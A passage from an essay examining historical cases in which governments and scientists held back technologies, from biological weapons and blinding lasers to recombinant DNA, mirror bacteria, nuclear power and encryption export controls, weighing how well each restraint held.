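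Iran itself is a bigger worry. It has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in November about the country's nuclear policy. Later that month, according to *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the head of the parliament's national security committee said members could very quickly pass a law to leave the treaty if the country's leaders decided to. If Iran left and built a bomb, it would be the first new nuclear state in twenty years.

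The nine nuclear-armed states are not giving up their weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. SIPRI expects the total to start rising, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that governments can limit how many states hold a weapon, at least for half a century, but apart from South Africa it provides no evidence that they can make the holders give it up.

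### Biological weapons

Several states had biological weapons programmes in the mid-twentieth century, and the American one was well advanced. The army had stocks of several agents, and trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that an aircraft could infect animals many kilometres downwind. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons anyway, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

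Nixon had good military reasons to end the biological weapons programme. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the wrong people. They are also cheap, so a superpower had little to gain from showing poorer countries how well they worked. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been making some of these arguments to officials since 1963, and he advised Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, during the review that led to the decision. His role suggests that outsiders can influence governments on such matters, though Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, also wanted to end the programme, so it might have ended without Meselson.

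The Biological Weapons Convention followed, which states began signing in 1972 and which came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, make or keep biological agents for hostile purposes, but they may work with the same organisms to make vaccines or for other peaceful ends. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends on the purpose of its work and the quantities it keeps. A visitor would find the purpose hard to establish, and the convention provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

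The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and at about the same time began a large expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, did much of the work. Together with military institutes, it employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. They worked on smallpox while the World Health Organization was eradicating the disease in a campaign the Soviet Union had proposed.

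Outsiders had clues but no proof. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and many Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. He later led the team that showed the victims had been downwind of the plant. The full scale of the programme became known only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

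The Biological Weapons Convention failed about as badly as a treaty can. The Soviet Union, one of its leading members, broke it on an industrial scale for some twenty years, and the other members couldn't prove it. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who defected in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were still working in secret. If that belief was common in Moscow, inspections might have done as much good by showing the Soviet government that the Americans had stopped as by catching Soviet cheating.

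Negotiators worked on a system of inspections for biological weapons from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and legitimate defence work. Joy had expected this difficulty with verifying work in biology.

The United States gave up biological weapons partly because its nuclear weapons left it with less use for them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still found biological weapons attractive enough to break a treaty over them, which shows that the United States was giving up something of value.

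As far as the public record shows, American restraint has lasted 57 years, and no government is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since Japan did in China during the Second World War. Sandberg partly attributes this to a strong taboo, which he thinks is limiting the spread of the weapons for now even though nobody enforces the treaty, but he also thinks the danger may soon grow. A taboo can restrain the many governments that never much wanted the weapons, but the Soviet case suggests that it does little to stop a determined government that expects to keep its work secret.

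### Weather modification

Cremer and Kemp claim that a treaty curtailed research on weather modification. Sceptics reply that the technology worked badly anyway. Both sides draw on the same history, Fleming's *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (2006).

According to Fleming, military interest grew rapidly in 1946, when a researcher at General Electric dropped dry ice into a freezer and saw his breath turn into a cloud of ice crystals. A colleague soon found that silver iodide smoke had a similar effect. Planners imagined drenching enemy troops, or making clouds rain before they reached enemy farmland. They noted that the prevailing winds would carry clouds seeded over Europe towards the Soviet Union. General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, said that the first nation to control when and where rain fell "will dominate the globe".

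In Operation Popeye, from 1967 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over parts of the Ho Chi Minh Trail to slow traffic during the Vietnam War. Almost nobody knew about the operation, including the government of Thailand, where the aircraft were based. The aircraft flew more than 2,600 sorties and used 47,000 silver iodide flares, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year.

The columnist Jack Anderson revealed the operation in March 1971. A year later Laird told senators that no cloud seeding was taking place over North Vietnam, but didn't mention that it was going on elsewhere in the region. In 1973 the Senate passed a resolution against environmental modification as a weapon of war, and in 1974 Senator Claiborne Pell forced the Defense Department to declassify a secret briefing on the subject. The Soviet Union saw a chance to embarrass the Americans and took the matter to the United Nations.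 The resulting treaty, usually called ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977 and came into force in 1978, when Laos became the twentieth country to ratify it. The Americans had been seeding clouds over Laos six years earlier.

ENMOD forbids the hostile use of techniques that change the environment if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The understandings attached to it define "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months or about a season, so a few days of extra rain on one road might not be covered. As with the biological weapons treaty, there are no routine inspections, and a member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. The treaty does not forbid research, and it explicitly protects peaceful uses.

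That is awkward for Cremer and Kemp, whose claim is about research, but the dates fit their account. Fleming says that federal money for applied weather modification dried up after 1979. Changnon and Lambright, in *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy*, date the decline to 1978 and describe it as a halving of the annual research and development budget. But they add that most officials, many scientists and the general public had come to believe, "rightly or wrongly", that the field had major scientific uncertainties and policy problems. The timing of Stormfury, the government's hurricane project, fits the treaty less well. According to the National Academies' *Climate Intervention* (2015), the project ran until 1983, five years after ENMOD came into force, but had seeded its last storm in 1971, before anyone signed the treaty.

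Fleming supports the sceptics on whether the technology worked. He writes that in 165 years nobody had shown a reliable, controllable way to modify the weather. In 2003 a committee of the National Academies also found no credible evidence that cloud seeding leads to predictable and verifiable results, though it thought some recent experiments with rain clouds in South Africa and Mexico were promising.

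But poor results had not stopped people from seeding clouds before. In the early 1950s, private rainmakers seeded clouds over nearly a tenth of the land area of the United States, and farmers and water districts paid them $3–5 million a year. When Fleming wrote, state and local money still funded routine seeding over about a third of the American West. The air force flew its 2,600 sorties without good evidence that they worked. Poor results therefore can't be the whole reason armies stopped using the technique. The exposure of Popeye and the treaty that followed probably contributed.

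Military interest in controlling the weather continued, and a 1996 study for the US Air Force discussed how American forces might "own the weather" by 2025. Fleming's history therefore supports a weaker claim than Cremer and Kemp's. Publicity and a treaty may have helped to end the use of a weapon of doubtful effectiveness. There is little sign that the treaty curtailed research, and nobody can tell whether countries would have complied with it if the weapon had worked well.

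Lawsuits are more likely than ENMOD to have slowed research. General Electric handed its cloud-seeding work to the military because it feared being sued over side effects. In October 1947 a joint project of the company and the armed forces seeded a hurricane off the coast of Florida and Georgia. The storm turned sharply west and hit Savannah. According to a meteorologist whom Fleming quotes, forecasters had expected the turn. But the National Academies say that investigations and threats of litigation followed, and that more than a decade passed before further experiments of this kind. In 1951 New York City faced 169 claims totaling more than $2 million after it hired a rainmaker to fill its reservoirs. The claimants won no damages but got a permanent injunction, and the city stopped seeding.

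### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely in battle. The weapons were close to ready by the early 1990s, when the US armed forces were developing several portable lasers that could damage eyes. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a laser at arms fairs. Ordinary military lasers for measuring distance or guiding bombs could also injure eyes, so the underlying technology was already in wide use.

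The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against blinding laser weapons, and Sweden had been raising the issue with other governments since the 1980s. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon changed its policy. On 13 October, states adopted the ban as a protocol to an existing convention on conventional weapons, and it came into force on 30 July 1998. In a statement quoted by Sandberg, the Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868, when exploding bullets were banned, that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle.

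The protocol is narrow. Members may not use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but they may use lasers that dazzle people temporarily or disable cameras and sensors. Blinding someone as a side effect of another legitimate use is not a breach. The protocol has no inspections, and they would be hard to design, because a dazzler and a blinding weapon can differ mainly in power and in the distance at which a soldier uses them. Sandberg thinks the newer weapons may partly circumvent the ban. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied.

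On the whole the ban has held for three decades. More than 100 states have joined, and no army is known to have tried to blind enemy troops in large numbers in that time. The best alternative explanation is that few armies wanted the weapon much. A laser needs a clear line of sight, goggles can block some wavelengths, and an army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. American commanders also had reason to fear other forces having the weapon, since a cheap laser could blind a pilot who had been expensive to train.

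So the sacrifice was small, which fits Sandberg's remark that interest in such weapons appears low. But armies that already own thousands of lasers capable of injuring eyes could turn them on people at almost no extra cost, and they have mostly not done so. The case is also attractive to people deciding where to put their effort, because the campaigners were few, they began before soldiers or companies depended on the weapon, and the United States changed its mind within weeks of the final negotiations. Of the four cases, this is the one in which outside pressure most plausibly decided the result, although the weapon was of modest importance.

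### Chemical weapons and three that armies never fielded

Maas also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons (which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion), and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Chemical weapons differ because armies used them on a large scale before most states gave them up.

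| Weapon | Who wanted it | Technically ready? | Who decided against it | Checks on compliance | How long restraint has lasted | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Many states, with the largest stocks in the United States and the Soviet Union | Yes, from 1915 | Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations and international inspections | Since 1997, with breaches, notably by Syria | Masks and suits protect troops; nuclear powers have deadlier weapons |
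| Radiological weapons | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Partly; field tests, but no weapon in regular service | Each government separately | None | Since about the 1950s | The material decays in storage and endangers its handlers |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | The US and Soviet air forces | No; a bomber carried a working reactor but did not run on it | President Kennedy, in 1961, for the United States | None | 65 years | Heavy shielding, danger in a crash, and the arrival of long-range missiles |
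| 10-gigaton bomb | Teller and some colleagues | No; only plans | US officials, who never backed it | None | Since 1954 | No military use |

Maas warns that, in hindsight, people too easily assume an unbuilt weapon was never viable. But it is fair to say that nobody needed Teller's bomb. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so splitting the same yield among *n* equal bombs multiplies the area by the cube root of *n*. A thousand 10-megaton bombs would therefore destroy about ten times the area of a single 10-gigaton bomb, and an enemy would find it much harder to stop them all.

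His warning applies better to another item on his list, the nuclear-powered cruise missile. The United States ran reactors for one on the ground in the early 1960s and cancelled it in 1964, partly because it would have been dangerous to test and would have trailed radiation over allied countries. In October 2025 Russia announced that its own version had flown 14,000 kilometres, which suggests that the American cancellation did not mean the idea was unworkable. American restraint had lasted six decades without a treaty, but it did not stop Russia from building the missile, although the missile probably gives Russia little that its ballistic missiles do not.

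Chemical weapons are the strongest case in the table, because they worked, many states had them, and giving them up meant destroying existing stocks. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Sandberg calls the enforcement organisation fairly effective and thinks the weapons could easily be far more widespread than they are. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and went on to use sarin and chlorine. Inspections did not prevent this, but they let investigators establish what Syria had done. Nobody managed to do the same for Biopreparat until its own scientists talked.

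## Civilian technologies held back, and controls that failed

Only governments wanted most of the weapons described above. Joy expected civilian technologies to be harder to give up because patients, investors and researchers want them too. In the best-known case of civilian restraint, though, the people who called for a halt were those who most wanted to do the experiments.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

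In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. Fredrickson, who after these events ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

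The technique soon became much easier. A newly isolated enzyme cut DNA so that the ends stuck to any other DNA cut in the same way, and at a conference in June 1973 somebody remarked that they could now combine any DNA. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a host cell. They asked only for careful thought about experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria.

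The experiments were feasible, since two Californian laboratories had already moved antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and nobody carried out inspections. But the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, mentions a company that sent out its enzymes with a notice that customers were not to use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the work.

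About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide what to do about the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted it to end. A British bacteriologist asked the members of one panel how many of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. Berg later said the debate turned when somebody suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge, proposed using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening a lawyer explained how an injured worker might sue. The next day the participants voted to resume most of the work under safeguards and defer the most dangerous experiments. Four or five people, including Watson, voted against.

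The NIH adopted the conference's statement as interim rules within a day and issued full guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria of which only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH had no legal power to regulate research, but it paid for most of this work and could withhold funding. The FDA later announced that it would approve products made with the technique only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Committees at each university did most of the checking, and they missed some violations. In 1977, for example, a San Francisco laboratory used a carrier for genes that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again.

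The pause lasted about seven months, though Peterson says experiments resumed only after the 1976 guidelines. Fredrickson reports no substantial loosening of the rules until the end of 1978, by which time tests had found little danger. The rules slowed some researchers. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team had to borrow a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech, which did not depend on NIH grants, avoided the restrictions on natural human DNA by building the gene from chemicals.

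Several things made the moratorium easy to keep. It was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment, the scientists knew one another, and most depended on the same funder. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, they also acted out of self-interest, accepting their own rules for fear that the government's would be harsher. Commercial interest was only just appearing. Shortly before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that two universities had secretly filed for a patent on a central technique. A 2025 essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that letting scientists regulate themselves this way eventually bred public distrust.

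Cobb also writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme. "Universally observed" can therefore apply only to scientists who worked in the open. Their restraint is still strong evidence that such scientists can stop promising work because they suspect a danger, before anyone has been hurt.

### Human cloning

In 1996, Dolly the sheep became the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from the adult and implanted the embryo in another sheep. She was the only live birth from 277 such eggs. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so a determined clinic could probably attempt to clone a human, though with many failed pregnancies. A few infertile people and some publicity seekers have wanted to try. But *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) found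 that supporters and opponents mostly agreed that an attempt would be unsafe.

Many national parliaments banned human reproductive cloning. Attempts at a worldwide treaty failed even though, according to *Variations and voids*, every country agreed that nobody should clone a baby. France and Germany proposed a treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. The United States, Spain and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, but several countries hoped to pursue that research. In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the decision for two years. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. It asks states to prohibit cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, which lets each state decide what that covers. At UNESCO, the UN's science and culture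 agency, a working group recommended a treaty in 2008, reversed its position in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. The agency dropped the matter in 2011. Its member states became more open to a ban in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress two years later.

No international body checks for human cloning, yet thirty years after Dolly nobody is known to have cloned a person. Sandberg thinks bans on human cloning succeeded simply because very few people want the technology, and this seems right. A sperm or egg donor could give an infertile couple most of what a clone would, at far less risk. The case shows that restraint can last without a treaty, but it is weak evidence about technologies that many people want.

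### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so the changes pass to later generations. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV needs to enter cells. He recruited couples in which only the father had HIV. A third child with edited genes was apparently born in 2019.

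More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars condemned the experiment a day after the announcement, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. In December 2019 a court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. His colleagues received lighter sentences, one of them suspended. China has since amended its civil and criminal codes to prohibit implanting edited embryos (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

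The checks that should have prevented the experiment failed. Zou and colleagues say the institution's ethics committee did not follow the regulations. The world found out largely because He wanted recognition, and a clinic that wanted only fees might have kept quiet. Still, scientists who seek fame now know that publicity can lead to prison, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment.

A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found that 70 had policies against heritable genome editing and none allowed it. In November 2026, Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* reported that still no country had a law explicitly permitting it. South Africa came close to being an exception when its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, but the council withdrew the section in 2025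 after criticism and is now consulting the public.

Much of this restraint has meant giving up little so far. Couples at risk of passing on a serious disorder can usually have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for example, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease. Editing would help only the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder. The method also isn't ready, because an edit may miss some of an embryo's cells, and nobody can check every cell without destroying the embryo. Editing for intelligence is even further off, because it would mean changing many genes whose combined effects nobody understands.

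Pressure to allow gene-edited babies is growing, however. Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) describes two teams that edited human embryos with a newer technique that changes a single letter of DNA. The technique caused much less damage to chromosomes, but it still missed some cells and altered some genes by mistake. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company testing gene editors for use on embryos, and names a San Francisco competitor, Preventive. American law forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports worries that companies will campaign to lift the ban or offer the service in a country with laxer laws.

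Many scientists never meant the halt to be permanent. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". If the technique becomes safe, the main reason for the moratorium will disappear. No one will know until then whether the ethical objections alone can sustain a ban.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

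In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations health officials should watch for in the wild. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, and critics feared that an altered strain would escape or that somebody would copy the work. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, and it lasted a year. Journals published both studies during the pause.

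In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. After these accidents, in October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten.

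In December 2017, a review system replaced the pause. Before funding work expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen, an agency had to refer it to a panel in the health department. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, and approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The funding agencies decided what to refer and read the definition narrowly, so the small number of referrals does not by itself show that scientists were avoiding risky work.

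Compliance depended largely on what scientists told their funders. In 2016 NIH officials asked the EcoHealth Alliance, a research group working with a laboratory in Wuhan, whether the pause covered its experiments on bat coronaviruses. The group argued that it did not, and the NIH let the work continue on condition that the group report any virus that grew unexpectedly well. In 2021 the NIH said that the group had failed to promptly report an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. Scientists could avoid the controls more simply by using private money. When Boston University scientists combined two strains of the covid-19 virus in 2022, federal officials complained that nobody had consulted them, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiment with its own money.

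President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further, ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to cover research that the government does not fund. A stricter review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect the next day, and the order directed officials to revise or replace that policy.

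The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis. The science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the deadline in September 2025. A broad definition without a settled policy can stop harmless work and leave scientists unsure what they may do. The administration also tied the issue to its view that covid-19 came from a laboratory. Cobb calls it a mistake to blame gain-of-function research for the pandemic, and the dispute has made it harder to discuss the experiments on their merits.

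Both funding halts show that one government can quickly stop most of a small field that depends on its money. Neither covered privately funded work or foreign work that the government didn't fund. It is impossible to say whether they prevented an accident, because accidents of this kind are rare and the 2014 halt lasted only three years.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things mostly use only one form of each. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and other microbes would struggle to digest it. It might therefore spread through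 people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to the creation of mirror bacteria. They supported the call with a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says that several of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. One signatory, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had held a federal grant for that work.

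Mirror bacteria also promised to be useful in medicine. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction, so they could make good drugs, and a vat of mirror bacteria could produce them in bulk. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* says that enthusiasm began to fade when synthetic biologists discussed the idea with scientists in other fields. Deepa Agashe, who studies bacterial evolution, pointed them to photosynthetic bacteria, which need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals. None of these has a handedness, so a mirror version would not need mirror-image food.

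Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think doing so is more than ten years away and will need a large investment. The signatories believe nobody is trying to build one now. With no programme to inspect, the only checks are funding decisions and scientists' knowledge of one another's work. ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells.

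In February 2026 the World Health Organization published questions and answers explaining how mirror life could cause catastrophic harm (ECOticias, *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life*, 2026). In March the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of its parts, including enzymes. BBC Science Focus reports that other biologists are learning to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and that combining the two lines of work could produce a mirror cell. The US National Academies have published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

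The halt on making mirror bacteria is still almost entirely voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, in the hope that governments would later take stronger action. It thought that regulating the technologies that lead to mirror bacteria would need more discussion. Scientists disagree about those technologies. Hardly anyone defends making the organism, but a mirror ribosome, which builds proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce and would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell. A rule that forbids only the finished organism would allow all the work leading up to it, while an earlier limit would hold back useful medicine.

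The restraint has held for almost two years, but nobody has yet had to give up anything they could have built. It may last, because companies can pursue mirror drugs by chemical synthesis without a living mirror cell, and no state has staked its prestige on making one. The campaigners also began before any industry depended on the technology, which Cobb thinks is the time to have the argument. But the halt rests on the consent of a few dozen laboratories, and it would be much weaker if the work became cheap enough for thousands of people to do.

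### Nuclear power

Unlike mirror bacteria, nuclear power was a working technology with eager customers. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, and government planners expected about 1,000 by the end of the century. But utilities cancelled more than 100 orders, and the number of reactors in operation peaked at about 110 around 1990.

No single authority decided to hold back nuclear power. Federal regulators kept tightening the safety rules, often when plants were half built, so builders had to tear out finished work. Local opponents went to court. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. It still hasn't, so this conditional moratorium has lasted fifty years. Compliance was never in doubt, because nobody can build a power station in secret.

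Delay itself was expensive, because utilities had to pay interest on a plant before it sold any electricity. Suppose a reactor costs $6 billion to build and its owner borrows at 10%. If construction takes six years, with equal spending at the end of each year, the debt on completion is about $7.7 billion. If the same work takes twelve years, the debt is about $10.7 billion. Opponents who could not get a plant banned could still make it ruinously expensive by delaying it. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham plant in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion. State and county officials refused to accept any plan for evacuating the area, and the plant never went into commercial service.

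Fear of accidents explains only part of the decline. Reactor orders had collapsed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and interest rates were high. But France, which had little coal or oil, built more than 50 reactors in the same period and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them, which shows that the technology was ready for a government determined to use it.

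The slowdown probably cost many lives, because coal supplied much of the electricity that reactors would have produced. Our World in Data puts the death rate from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power, counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so at these rates, replacing coal with one such reactor would prevent nearly 200 deaths a year. The number would be lower where coal plants have good filters. Germany began closing its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and fossil fuels filled much of the gap. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

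In a medical example of harmful caution, Grace says the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Both cases support the view that societies can hold back valuable technologies for decades. They are also a warning to campaigners, because the same methods can block technologies that would have saved lives.

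American restraint on nuclear power is weakening. Two new reactors in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than double the planned cost. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart, and in 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

### How people escaped controls on encryption, drugs and stem cells

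In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and in practice could usually export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found one by trial in eight days, using the idle time of about 120 computers. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Intelligence agencies and the police wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments and criminals. Banks, software companies and privacy campaigners wanted strong encryption, which was already available.

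Sandberg attributes the failure to the portability of code and the growth of internet trade. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, and copies soon circulated abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the software. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products, and a 1999 survey counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States. The government abandoned most of the export limits in 2000.

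The controls did keep encryption weak for many ordinary users for several years, which the intelligence agencies may have considered worthwhile. They also left many websites vulnerable. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick these sites into using the weak keys designed for export.

Some controls work even on the internet. In 2006 the United States restricted online gambling by banning banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Sandberg says that people still got around the law, but that it prevented the growth of a market aimed at Americans. Gambling sites relied on banks to collect their money, so the government could restrict them in a way it could not restrict a free encryption program, which anyone could copy.

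Governments have put far more money and police into drug prohibition than into the encryption rules. Almost every country has joined the UN treaties that limit drugs such as heroin and cocaine to medical and scientific use, and governments enforce them with border searches, crop destruction and prison. Even so, the UN's drugs office estimated that 316 million people used an illegal drug in 2023. Demand is strong, the techniques are old, and the profits pay for new ways to evade the law. Chemists slightly alter a banned molecule to make one that is not yet banned. Sandberg also mentions a simpler way of making fentanyl. This opioid is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so smugglers need to carry much less of it. When China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, suppliers there switched to selling the ingredients, and Mexican gangs made the drug instead.

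Prohibition has failed as a ban, though it may still keep consumption below what a legal market would produce. It suppressed research, including the search for medical uses, much more effectively than it suppressed sales, because scientists need licences, grants and a good reputation. Sandberg says that studies of the banned drugs fell drastically and that research on psychedelics is only now recovering.

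The limits on embryonic stem cells targeted researchers from the start, but only those with federal money. The cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and scientists and patients' groups hoped to use them to treat diabetes and spinal injuries. Obtaining them normally means destroying a human embryo. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms embryos. Two years later James Thomson, at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells with money from a private company, Geron.

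In 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, but only from lines that already existed. Officials counted 61 such lines, but only about 20 proved usable. Officials could check compliance fairly easily through grant accounts, and some laboratories bought separate equipment to avoid spending federal money on ineligible lines. Others turned to private donors or moved abroad. States began funding the research to keep scientists from leaving, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for it. President Obama lifted the restriction to older lines in 2009, but a 1996 ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos remains.

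The policy worked if its purpose was to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, but it failed to stop the research because it left every other source of money open. A substitute later did more than the policy to reduce the demand for embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary cells from adult mice into cells very like embryonic ones, and a year later he did the same with human cells. He worked in Kyoto, where the American funding rules did not apply.

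## What the historical cases prove about future restraint

Most technologies that people have held back also faced other obstacles, such as high cost, poor design or a good substitute. This makes it hard to estimate from past cases how likely the next attempt at restraint is to succeed.

### Maas's collection of cases

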